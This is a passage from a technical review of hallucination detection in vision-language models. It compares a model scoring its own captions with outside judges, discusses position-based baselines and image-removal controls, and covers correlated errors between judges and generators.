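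The two findings can both be true, because marking the right span and giving a whole sentence a low score are different tasks, and a judge may be good at one but poor at the other. A wrong number is a short span with obvious edges, so a system that detects it will mark the same characters as the annotators, while an invented scene may run over several sentences. A question that asks for a number also indicates where to look.

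### Do the rankings hold?

The teams' ranking on human-written text resembled their ranking on random model responses, though not always closely. The rank correlation ranged from 0.575, for labelled Corr in Chinese, to 0.910, for IoU in Italian. The correlation between rankings on human-written and preselected responses was higher, from 0.861 to 0.973.

Systems get credit for marking nothing in a response that has no marks, which probably explains much of the difference. In Chinese, where nearly half the random responses have no marks, TÜRKSAT came second on human-written text by labelled Corr but only joint fourteenth on random responses, with 0.487 against the baseline's 0.480. The team SIT came seventeenth on human-written text and sixth on random responses. A system that marks readily does well on human-written text and loses points on random responses, even if it recognises errors equally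 well in both.

Vázquez and colleagues also warn against trusting small differences on the leaderboard. They resampled the test set 25,000 times and found that the English winner's rank could lie anywhere from 1 to 10. The warning is sensible, but the published intervals look too wide. The do-nothing baseline's English score is a simple proportion, 15.5% of 1,201 responses. The usual 95% interval would be about 13% to 18%, but the leaderboard gives 3% to 30%. Resampling related responses together would widen the interval, though hardly by that much. The gap of 0.008 in labelled Corr between the first two English systems means little however the intervals are calculated, but the gap of 0.11 between the first and the tenth is probably real.

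## Does a model detect its own errors better than an outside reader does?

LLaVA-NeXT had a higher F1 on its own text, but that text also contained more errors, so the result doesn't settle whether a model detects its own errors better than an outside reader does.

### What the author's states could add

Suppose a model is describing a photograph of four apples, and after "There are" it gives "three" a probability of 0.45 and "four" 0.40. It writes "There are three apples". Someone who runs the same model over the sentence can recover both probabilities, but an outside reader has only the sentence and the image, and can't tell how close the choice was. If models tend to be wrong where they nearly wrote something else, a model scoring its own text uses information that an outside reader lacks.

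*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model's internal states predict hallucination before it writes anything. Eight vision-language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters answered 10,000 questions about images from six benchmarks. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference and labelled it hallucinated or not. Small neural networks then learned to predict the label from states that the model computes before its first token. Some networks used the average output of the visual encoder, some used the state at the last image patch, and some used the state at the last token of the question, which can draw on both the image and the question.

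The state at the end of the question worked best. With states from the final layer, AUROC averaged 0.873 over the eight models, compared with 0.694 for the encoder's output. Gemma 3 12B reached 0.935, while FastVLM-7B was an exception at 0.614.

These figures are high for a prediction made before the answer exists, but the answer is often nearly settled by then. Two thirds of the questions ask for a yes or no, and the model converts its final-layer state at the end of the question into the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The mixture of questions probably also raises the figures, because hallucination rates ranged from 5.9% to 46.9% across eight domains, so a network can improve its predictions just by recognising the kind of question. Within each domain the average AUROC was below 0.873, ranging from 0.456 for questions about time and video to 0.863 for recognising attributes. All the results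 come from one random seed.

An outside judge also has an internal state at the end of the question, but that state reflects how likely the judge itself is to answer wrongly. The judge computes it before processing the caption, so a score based on that state is the same for "There are three apples" and "There are five apples". The score can predict the author's error only to the extent that the judge and author fail on the same questions. If a person planted the error, the question's difficulty is of little use in predicting it.

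Models often fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, measured this with three text-only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and five sets of factual and mathematical questions. They trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly, using either that model's internal states at the end of the question or another model's. On the full test sets, probes using another model's states did about as well on the mathematical questions, and on the factual questions for two of the three models. Any two models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so one model's errors are a good predictor of another's.

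Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own states now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, which was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they still had no advantage in mathematics. The factual result suggests that a model's states contain some information about its own memory that another model's states lack. But the selection also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any part of its score that reflects the outside model's own success is misleading on every selected question.

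### What an outside reader can do without them

Whether an image supports a sentence depends only on the image and the sentence, so a judge that perceived everything correctly would gain nothing from the internal states of the model that wrote the sentence. Those states help only when the judge can't tell from the image whether the sentence is supported, and they should become less useful as judges improve.

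Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) make a similar case for text in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*. They argue that a sentence contradicting its source should alter the attention patterns of any transformer that reads the two together, whichever model wrote the sentence. If so, any competent reader should register the mismatch.

A model that scores its own text may also repeat the mistakes it made while writing, a weakness that outside scoring can avoid. If the model miscounted the apples in an image, it will probably miscount them again. A second pass will usually expose a random sampling error, though, because the model gave another word a much higher probability.

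Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 errors. Self-scoring catches 80% of the slips and 20% of the misperceptions, while an outside judge catches 60% of both. The outside judge then catches 60 errors whatever the mix. Self-scoring catches 68 if 80 of the errors are slips, but only 38 if 30 are. A model that always writes its most probable token makes none of these slips, which are the errors self-scoring detects best.

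### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Researchers use "cross-model" for several different experiments. The invented AUROC values below show why the difference matters. Each reader has its own probe.

| | Text by model A | Text by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Reader B | 0.92 | 0.88 |

As a test of whether the probe works on another generator's text, reader A and its probe score B's text instead of A's, and AUROC falls by 0.04. Reader B also does better on A's text than on B's, so A's text is easier to score, and the drop doesn't show that A is better at detecting its own errors.

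Comparing self-scoring with outside scoring requires holding the text fixed and changing the reader. Reader B scores better than reader A by 0.02 both on A's text, where B is the outside reader, and on B's own text, so authorship makes no difference.

A probe is a set of weights fitted to one judge's hidden states. There is no reason for those weights to work on another judge's hidden states, which may have a different number of dimensions. In practice, a developer who changes the judge reuses the labelled text and the training method but fits a new probe.

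*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of hallucination detection in text, classes most hidden-state probes as usable with a separate reader. It does not class scores based on token probabilities this way, since they are meant to measure the generator's own uncertainty. Belikova and Rykov also ask researchers to state when they use a separate reader, because it changes what the score measures. This seems right, although an outside reader's probabilities can still help detect hallucinations, as they did in the force-decoding experiments by Quevedo and colleagues.

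### Moving a probe to another generator's text

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, tested this approach most carefully, using a text-only benchmark, RAGTruth. It contains responses from six models that were asked to answer questions, write summaries or describe data from a supplied document. Annotators marked the content that the document does not support. A separate model reads the document, the question and the response. The method averages that model's middle-layer hidden states over the response tokens, and a logistic regression turns the average into a probability of hallucination.

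After training on 15,090 responses, probes on four readers with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 test responses. Part of this performance comes from mixing responses from generators that hallucinate at very different rates, from 9.3% of responses for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B. When Rathmayr and colleagues scored each generator's responses separately, the best reader averaged 0.857.

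All six generators also appear in the training data, so the probes were refitted with one generator left out and the test documents still excluded from training. AUROC changed by an average of −0.003, with an interval from −0.018 to +0.013 across generators. A probe trained on five of the generators therefore works nearly as well on the sixth.

But all six generators date from 2023. The best reader's two lowest results were on GPT-4 (0.811) and GPT-3.5 (0.824), which made the fewest errors, so a modern generator's errors may be even harder to detect. Rathmayr and colleagues also didn't train a probe on any generator's own states, though they could have for the four with open weights, so their results don't show how much accuracy an auditor loses by using an outside reader.

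How a model's judgement is read affects how well it detects errors. When the same four models were asked whether any part of the response was unsupported, their probability of answering "yes" gave AUROC values of only 0.418 to 0.728. Some of the gap is probably because the probes had thousands of labelled examples, while the question had a single untuned wording.

Rathmayr and colleagues also probed the reader's state just before the response, the outside reader's equivalent of the state that worked best in *HALP*. The AUROC was about 0.52 for all four readers. This agrees with the argument that such a state contains little information about another author's answer, but the figure is suspiciously low. Hallucination rates differ so much between the three types of task in the test set that a probe that only recognised the task would reach about 0.73 there. The 0.52 comes from a sample of the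 training set, whose mix of tasks may differ, but there may also have been a problem with how they extracted the state or fitted the probe.

### Moving to another judge

Singh and colleagues compared seven open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, as readers on the same task. They trained separate classifiers for each model, using features such as how much each attention head attends to the source document and how concentrated that attention is. On RAGTruth, the best AUROC for each reader lay between 0.814 and 0.837. A 3-billion-parameter Llama did slightly better than the 8-billion version.

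The readers may look more alike than they are, because every classifier also receives features that don't depend on the reader: a score from the same separate hallucination detector, the ratio of the answer's length to the source's, and the word overlap between the two. Singh and colleagues report that the attention features account for over 88% of the importance in one component of the classifier. However, for Qwen2.5-7B, attention features make up 95% of all features (1,568 of 1,647), so the remaining features may contribute more than their share.

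Singh and colleagues also report a lead of about 7 to 10 points over ReDeEP, a detector that reads the generator's own states. They didn't run both methods on the same responses with the same training, so this isn't a controlled test of self-scoring. They cite an AUROC of 0.733 for ReDeEP, while Rathmayr and colleagues cite 0.824 on Llama-2-13B's responses. The lead nearly disappears against the higher figure. Singh and colleagues also don't show how a classifier does on each generator's text, because the processed dataset had no generator labels. Their figures for individual generators come from artificial groups of 377 responses.

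Both studies found that several models can serve as the reader, but neither tested whether a probe fitted to one reader works on another. Rathmayr and colleagues expect that it would not. Even running the same reader at a different numerical precision lowered their AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16, so an auditor who updates or compresses a judge should treat it as a new one.

### Two readers, one text

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested hallucination detectors on text from their own model and from other models. Five text-only models with 7 to 70 billion parameters wrote long factual answers. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, labelled the names, dates, citations and similar details in them as supported or not. For each model, Obeso and colleagues used that model's own answers to train a detector consisting of a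 linear probe and small trainable additions to the model's weights. They then ran each detector on the answers of all five models.

AUROC on other models' text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC on a model's own text. Detectors built on larger models did better on every generator's text, and all detectors did better on text by smaller models. If the advantage of larger models holds throughout, a large outside reader is better than a small model at finding the small model's own errors. But the larger models' detectors also had more trainable parameters, which may explain some of their lead.

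Labelling errors make such small differences harder to interpret. In a test with planted errors, the labelling method caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. Random labelling errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5, so they may hide some of the difference between self-scoring and outside scoring.

Developers who change judges need to train a new probe, but they may be able to reuse their existing labels. In the study, a detector on Mistral-Small-24B did almost as well after training on answers by Llama-3.1-8B as after training on Mistral's own answers, with a difference of at most 0.02.

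*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) reports the most direct comparison on fixed text. Detectors had to find the first token of each hallucinated span in answers that Mistral-7B had written from supplied documents. One set of detectors used Mistral's own states, and the other used states from SmolLM2, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, as it read the same answers. The table gives AUPRC, for which chance is 0.005.

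| How the detector labels tokens | Mistral reads its own text | SmolLM2 reads Mistral's text |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| With a recurrent network over the text | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network plus sequence rules | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same with added attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT, a text encoder, plus sequence rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The sequence rules come from a conditional random field, a component that learns which labels tend to follow which and chooses the best sequence as a whole. The smaller outside reader scored higher in all three versions with this component and lower in both versions without it. Its best score was 0.242, compared with 0.221 for the other reader.

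This shows that a model's own states don't always give the best score, but it is weak evidence that an outside reader is better. There were only 57 first tokens to find among 11,914, and Gupta and Buscaldi ran each detector with one random seed. Their choice of layers adds uncertainty. When they replaced the selected layers with random ones in a different self-scoring test, the simplest detector's AUPRC rose from 0.330 to 0.380, a gain more than twice the difference between 0.242 and 0.221. They also suspect that reading a fixed number of layers misses more of the signal in Mistral than in the smaller models, which would put self-scoring at a disadvantage here.

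The outside reader's lead was larger when the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 read text by SmolLM2. On 265 first tokens, Gemma reached an AUPRC of 0.471, compared with 0.362 for SmolLM2 reading its own text. Gemma is also the more capable model, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of authorship. That matters less to an auditor, who can choose the better reader.

### When the evidence is an image

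In the experiments with documents, every reader receives the evidence as text. Models may split the words differently, but no words are lost. If the document has "three" where the response has "five", both numbers are in the input. This may be why a reader with half a billion parameters can detect errors almost as well as one with 9 billion.

To check how many apples are in a photograph, each judge has to count them from the output of its own visual encoder, and different judges may get different numbers. The study by Obeso and colleagues is closer to this case than the RAGTruth studies are, because its readers had to supply facts about the world themselves. Larger readers did better in that study. The choice of judge could likewise matter far more with images than with documents.

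Ehsan and colleagues found that their probes on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, improved greatly when they used the states of the image patches as well as those of the response. The judge's states at the response's words evidently didn't contain everything useful about the image. *Grounding Probes* averages only the response's states, so its method might lose more information with images than with documents.

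Ehsan and colleagues also come closest to a multimodal comparison based on hidden states. Their probes performed almost equally well on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, with average Corr values of 0.440 and 0.446 for the same type of probe. Qwen3-VL is also one of the five generators in SHEEP, so the probes sometimes read text by their own model. But the results aren't broken down by generator, and a comparison of two models from one family is weak evidence about judges with different visual encoders. There seems to be no published multimodal study of hidden states like the grid by Obeso and colleagues. SHEEP would suit one, since all five of its generators have open weights and could also serve as readers.

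HalDec-Bench allows part of this comparison for stated verdicts, because some of its judges also wrote captions. The three judges with higher average scores than Llama-4 (400B) all did better on Llama-4's captions than on GPT-4o's, by 2.3 to 6.1 points of AUROC on a scale of 100. Llama-4 (400B) did 7.2 points worse on the captions from its own family. Gemini-3-Pro scored 21.6 points lower on its own captions than on GPT-5's, while the next three judges scored 9 to 12 points lower on Gemini-3-Pro's captions than on GPT-5's. GPT-5 showed no such weakness on its own captions.

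Some of these figures are based on few errors, but they show no general advantage for self-scoring. A model that misperceives an image while writing may tend to misperceive it again while judging, which would explain the results for Llama-4 and Gemini-3-Pro.

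## Can a score look accurate without depending on the image?

A high AUROC doesn't show what a score is based on. If a captioning model makes most of its errors near the end, a score that simply rises through the caption will look accurate without using the image. In their Princeton study of internal signals, Chen and colleagues tested how much seven methods depend on this pattern. The methods were negative log-likelihood, entropy, Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS. Six open models each described the same 5,000 COCO photographs, and each method scored the objects in a model's captions from that model's own signals. A program called CHAIR provided the labels.

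### How CHAIR labels an object

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It covers the 80 kinds of object that COCO's annotators outlined in the photographs. The program makes each word of a caption singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. It treats "hot dog" as a single term so that it doesn't count as a dog.

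It then compares the caption's objects with two lists, the objects outlined in the image and those that people mention in COCO's reference captions. An object on neither list counts as hallucinated. CHAIR needs both lists because the annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, while people leave many objects out of their captions. The results give two rates:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}.$$

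If a caption mentions apples, a banana, a knife and a table, and only the banana is missing from the image, the caption's CHAIR$_i$ is 1/4. The score would be the same if the caption said "five apples" and the image showed three, because CHAIR doesn't check numbers, colours or positions.

Matching words without their context also produces false labels. If a caption says an empty park would be a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination. Some models used "orange" as a colour so often that Chen and colleagues excluded the word. As a further check, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 remove words that did not refer to objects in the image. This removed 10 to 15% of the objects for three of the models, but the main results held.

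Claude saw only the captions, so this check could not correct errors in COCO's labels. *DASH* (2025) re-examined 137 cases in which a model reported an object that COCO lists as absent, and found 31 ambiguous. *RePOPE* (2025) found more errors among objects that COCO lists as present than among those it lists as absent, and correcting the labels changed the ranking of models. If annotators tend to overlook small background objects, which models often mention late, some late "hallucinations" will be real objects, and position will look more predictive than it is.

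### A baseline that never sees the image

Chen and colleagues propose a baseline that uses only the position of an object's first token, counted from the start of the caption. A second version divides this position by the caption's length. The averages below cover all six models. Chance is 50 for AUROC and 21.4 for AUPRC.

| Score | Average AUROC | Average AUPRC | AUROC, LLaVA-1.5-13B | AUROC, Qwen3VL-8B |
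|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | 81.3 | 50.4 | 81.4 | 79.3 |
| PAS | 81.2 | 48.7 | 83.4 | 77.1 |
| Position divided by length | 80.5 | 49.0 | 84.6 | 74.2 |
| Position | 79.7 | 45.5 | 83.2 | 73.9 |
| GLSim | 79.5 | 49.3 | 82.8 | 64.7 |
| Internal Confidence | 76.2 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 69.1 |
| Contextual Lens | 73.2 | 43.4 | 82.3 | 67.4 |
| Entropy | 71.9 | 42.2 | 73.6 | 68.5 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 70.3 | 41.0 | 72.2 | 66.5 |

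Scoring by position alone comes within 1.6 points of the best method's average AUROC. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position divided by length beats all seven methods. SVAR's lead over position is clearer in AUPRC, and for Qwen3VL-8B, SVAR also leads by more than five points of AUROC.

Position predicts errors less well on Objects365, a second image collection. Its AUROC there averaged 66.0, compared with 71.4 for GLSim, and was only 56.8 for Qwen3VL-8B. On COCO, position remained competitive for two newer models. Its AUROC was 78.3 for Qwen3.5-9B, where the best method reached 79.7, and 76.3 for InternVL3.5-8B, where the best reached 78.3.

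Rohrbach and colleagues had already reported late errors in 2018, when they found that hallucinated objects appeared on average at position 6 in sentences averaging 9 words. They suspected that earlier words trigger later errors, because "kitchen" often came before a hallucinated "sink". Chen and colleagues suggest another reason, that models describe large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to recognise, later.

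### Deleting and replacing the earlier sentences

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS all correlate with a word's position at 0.70 or more. This doesn't prove that they depend on position, because a good detector would also give later words higher scores if those words were more often wrong.

To separate the two, Chen and colleagues changed the text before an object while keeping the object and the image the same. First, they deleted every sentence before the one containing the object and recomputed the object's score. This moves the object closer to the start, but it also removes what the earlier sentences said about the scene. In a second test, they instead replaced each earlier sentence with a vague one of similar length, such as a remark that the overall composition is balanced. This removes most of the information but keeps the object in nearly the same position.

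The change that deletion causes beyond replacement is therefore the part due to position:

$$\text{share due to position} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{delete}} - \Delta_{\text{replace}}}{\Delta_{\text{delete}}}.$$

If deleting the earlier text lowers a score by 1.0 and replacing it lowers the score by 0.3 (invented numbers), position accounts for 70% of the drop from deletion. Chen and colleagues used only objects from the fifth sentence onwards, so there was enough earlier text to change. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 20% of the drop in Contextual Lens, 67% in GLSim, 93% in SVAR and 98% in PAS.

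"Position" here includes the amount of text before the word, which directly affects both attention scores. More text gives PAS more to add up and leaves less attention for the image in SVAR. The scores' dependence on position may therefore come largely from their formulas rather than from anything the model has learned about where errors occur.

Internal Confidence doesn't change under either intervention, because it ignores the caption's other words. Negative log-likelihood rises when the earlier sentences are removed, probably because a word is harder to predict without its context. Position accounts for about 46% of that rise. So likelihood also depends on the surrounding text, but not in a way that would make it look more accurate when errors come late in the caption.

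These interventions are a small test of whether a model can score text it did not write. After the change, LLaVA-1.5-13B is reading sentences it did not write, and its score for the same object in the same photograph changes. Scores depended less directly on position for Qwen3VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. This dependence does not clearly keep weakening in the newest models. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for the smaller shift in position, the scores for Qwen3.5-9B followed position about as closely as those for Qwen3VL-8B.

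### When a pooled average reverses the trend

Independent work on attention shows that a signal can appear to reflect the image when it mostly reflects a word's position in the caption. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attention LLaVA-1.5-7B gave to the image at each object word in captions for 5,000 COCO photographs. Averaged over all positions, correct objects received more attention than hallucinated ones, which is the pattern SVAR relies on. But at most positions, hallucinated objects received at least as much attention as correct ones.

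Attention seems to predict errors because it declines through the caption and errors tend to come late. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose that in the first half of captions the average attention is 0.30 for correct objects and 0.32 for hallucinated ones, and in the second half it is 0.20 and 0.22. If 80% of correct objects but only 20% of hallucinated ones are in the first half, the overall averages are 0.28 for correct objects and 0.24 for hallucinated ones.

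Repetition has a similar effect. Models attend more to the image when they first mention an object, and they repeat correct objects more often than hallucinated ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions, the difference in attention between correct and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

### Taking the image away

A score that depends on the image should become useless without it. Chen and colleagues gave each model its original captions with a plain gray image, kept the labels from the real photographs, and measured AUPRC again. Negative log-likelihood, entropy and Internal Confidence fell to about chance or below. Contextual Lens and GLSim generally fell to just above chance.

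On both LLaVA models and InstructBLIP-7B, SVAR and PAS kept most of their performance at detecting errors in photo descriptions even when the model no longer had access to the photos. They depended on the image in some other models, where removing access to it lowered SVAR's performance on Qwen3VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B and PAS's on InternVL2-8B. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method behaves the same way in every judge.

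Chen and colleagues also used the gray image to sort the hallucinations. They classed an error as language-based if the model still predicted the hallucinated word without the photograph, and as image-sensitive otherwise. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the five methods that use hidden states or attention beat likelihood and entropy by 0.12 to 0.24 AUPRC on language-based errors. On image-sensitive errors, these five methods had no such advantage, and some scored up to 0.11 lower.

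The language-based errors are words that the judge itself would have predicted from the preceding text. A person who writes "banana" under a picture of apples has no reason to choose words that LLaVA would predict, so the advantage of these methods over plain likelihood may shrink on human text. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

In one test, the models were asked to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, so that errors would come earlier. Scores were then compared for objects that appeared in both the new and the original captions. LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinated much earlier, and SVAR and PAS, which had been two of the strongest detectors, fell close to chance and became two of the weakest. Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim did better than both. The decline was smaller for Qwen3VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The judge and generator stayed the same, so the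 instruction about the order of description was enough to cause the decline.

### An early error in a short human caption

Another author can change the order, the length and the placement of errors all at once. Suppose a photograph shows three apples and a knife on a table, and a person writes: "A banana lies beside three apples on a wooden table. There is a knife behind them." Counting each word as one token gives these positions:

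| Object | In the image | Position | Position divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | No | 2 | 0.13 |
| Apples | Yes | 6 | 0.38 |
| Table | Yes | 10 | 0.63 |
| Knife | Yes | 14 | 0.88 |

A score based on position ranks the banana as the least suspect object, and dividing by length doesn't help. If the developer set a threshold at position 60 using a model's longer captions, the score would flag nothing. The score would also generally make short captions look more accurate than long ones, which is a problem for a benchmark that compares people with models.

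A detector that combines position with real evidence from the image can fail in the same way. *HaloProbe* makes the combination explicit. One classifier estimates the probability $f$ that an object is correct, using internal signals and training data balanced so that position and repetition don't predict the label. Another estimates the probability $g$ from position and repetition alone. The final probability that the object is correct is

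$$p = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}.$$

Suppose the internal signals give the banana an $f$ of 0.2, but in the training captions 97% of objects mentioned this early were correct, so $g$ is 0.97. Then $p$ is 0.194/(0.194 + 0.024), or 0.89, and the banana passes. With no information about where this author makes mistakes, $g$ would be 0.5 and $p$ would stay at 0.2.

Zohrabi and colleagues designed this method for a model's own captions, where $g$ is useful. For text the model did not write, a developer could replace $g$ for each author and keep $f$, provided that $f$ still works on such text. An ordinary probe mixes the two in the same weights, so $g$ can't be replaced on its own. HalluShift++ may have this problem, since relative position was its most important feature.

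How often people make early errors is an open question. The human-written responses that Mickus and colleagues collected contain exactly one marked span more often than the models' responses do, so there is less opportunity for errors to accumulate towards the end. But these errors were deliberate and appeared in answers to questions, so they are weak evidence about ordinary captions.

Chen and colleagues ran one experiment in which one model scored another's captions. They paired four models in every combination, but tested only Contextual Lens and GLSim. Whichever model had written the captions, Contextual Lens always did worst with Gemma-4-E4B as the judge, and GLSim always did worst with Qwen3VL-8B. This suggests that the judge matters more than the generator for these two methods, though they draw no strong conclusion. They did not test SVAR or PAS, which should be the methods most affected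 by a change in where errors occur.

### Signals that do use the image

Internal Confidence, likelihood and entropy are much less exposed to this problem. They fall to chance when a gray image replaces the photograph, which is good evidence that they depend on the photograph, even though they look weaker in the standard comparison.

Prompted judges also use the image. Cai and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on misleading explanations, replacing each image with a blank one. The gap between rejection rates for wrong and right answers shrank for nearly every judge, and the discrimination measure $d'$ fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition.

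The weaker signals also add information to the stronger ones. Chen and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the scores for 5,000 training images, adding methods in groups, and tested them on the usual 5,000 images. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the AUPRC rose as follows:

| Scores in the ensemble | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| Adding SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| Adding Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
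| Adding Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| Adding likelihood and entropy | 0.71 |

SVAR and PAS added almost nothing to position, while likelihood and entropy, the two weakest methods on their own, raised the AUPRC by 0.05 when added last. Position divided by length reaches 0.56 alone, so the full ensemble improves on the better simple baseline by about 0.15 rather than 0.20. SVAR and PAS added substantially more in Qwen3VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. But the full ensemble still includes position, and its weights were fitted to captions in which errors tend to come late. A developer would have to refit it, preferably without position, before using it on another author's text.

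### Controls that tell the cases apart

A position-only baseline is the easiest control to run, since it needs no model. The developer computes both versions of the baseline on the same labelled text and reports how much the detector improves on them. If the text comes from several authors, the developer has to do this for each author separately, because mixing short, accurate captions with long, inaccurate ones would make position look informative. A stricter control compares only words at similar positions, as Zohrabi and colleagues did.

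Position is only one of the clues in the text. Certain objects, phrases and kinds of claim are more often wrong than others, and judges in HalDec-Bench favoured opening sentences even when they saw each sentence alone. Giving a judge the caption without the image shows how accurate it can be using only such clues. Models can get many answers right without images. *MMGist* (2026) gave five models the questions from image benchmarks without the images, and the models answered 66.7% correctly on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge.

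The text-only control has to be strong enough to find the clues in the text. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on patterns of correlation between neurons detect hallucinated responses better than a text-only probe in all three models tested. But the text-only probe used an average of word vectors, which discards word order and position. The result therefore shows that the internal signals contain more than simple word statistics, but it doesn't show that they depend on the image. A language model trained on the same labels would be a stronger control, since text-only systems in the SHROOM-Visions competition did well on some kinds of text.

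Replacing the image tests whether the detector depends on it. A blank image gives the judge no evidence, while a different photograph gives it evidence for the wrong scene. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), which concerns words that depend on a speaker's viewpoint, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.703 with no image, 0.633 with an empty one and 0.266 with an unrelated one. Llama-4-Scout's accuracy rose from 0.391 with no image to 0.484 with an unrelated one. A developer should therefore run both tests and keep the labels from the original image, as Chen and colleagues did.

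Even a large change in score when the image is removed doesn't always mean that the judge was using the image well. In *PragMatch* (2026), models had to distinguish text that clashes with its image for a communicative purpose from text that simply doesn't match. Three of the four models did better without the image. InternVL2.5-8B improved from 7.4% of pairs correct to 47.1%. With the image and a plain prompt, it had recognised 98.0% of the mismatches but only 7.7% of the purposeful clashes, so it was calling nearly everything a mismatch. Removing the image may mainly have made it less likely to give that answer.

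Matched captions that differ in one word avoid several of these problems. Mickus and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 benchmark that put single-word substitutions into correct captions. "A banana lies beside a knife" and "An apple lies beside a knife" have the same length and the same object position, so a position-only score gives both the same value. A text-only judge could still prefer the more plausible sentence. To rule this out, the developer can use the same two captions with a second photograph, in which the banana is there and the apple is not. The expected results are:

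| What the score follows | Blank image | Two captions, first photograph | The same captions, second photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Accuracy hardly changes | Same score for both | Same score for both |
| Plausible wording | Accuracy hardly changes | Prefers one caption | Prefers the same caption |
| The image | Accuracy falls to about chance | Prefers the true caption | Prefers the other caption |

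Real detectors will often fall between these rows, so the size of each change matters. A detector that passes this test responds to the image, but it may still miss real errors, which HalDec-Bench showed are harder to catch than planted ones.

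## What goes wrong when the judge is not the generator, and how can it be checked?

A judge's scores can depend on the image and still be biased toward one generator. The judge may make the same mistakes as that generator, or be more likely to accept claims written in its style. These errors don't average out, so even a large benchmark can rank two generators in the wrong order.

### When the judge makes the author's mistake

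If a generator miscounts partly hidden apples and writes "five", another model will catch the error only if it doesn't also count five. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

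Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Wrong answer keys could explain some of that, since two models that are both right will agree on an answer scored as wrong. Still, switching to a strong judge from another company probably gives less independence than it seems to.

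Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such similarity affects a judge's scores. Their measure of similarity adjusts for the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 25% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 8%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.33. If they actually agree on 50%, $\kappa$ is 0.25. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

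Goel and colleagues had nine text-only judges mark free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

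*Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the objects that vision-language models invent to associations learned from objects that often appear together. It found this weakness, to varying degrees, across mainstream models. Two models with similar training data could therefore easily make the same mistake, such as adding a sink to the description of a kitchen photo that doesn't show one.

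A single model's errors are also far from random. In *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026), 94.2% of the wrong labels in a fine-grained classification test repeated a confusion that had already occurred on other images. Wrong answers were closer in meaning to the right answer than random answers were. A model that mislabels Bramleys as Granny Smiths will probably do so again. This suggests that a second model that mislabels Bramleys is more likely to label them "Granny Smiths" than "bananas", though the experiment did not compare mistakes between models.

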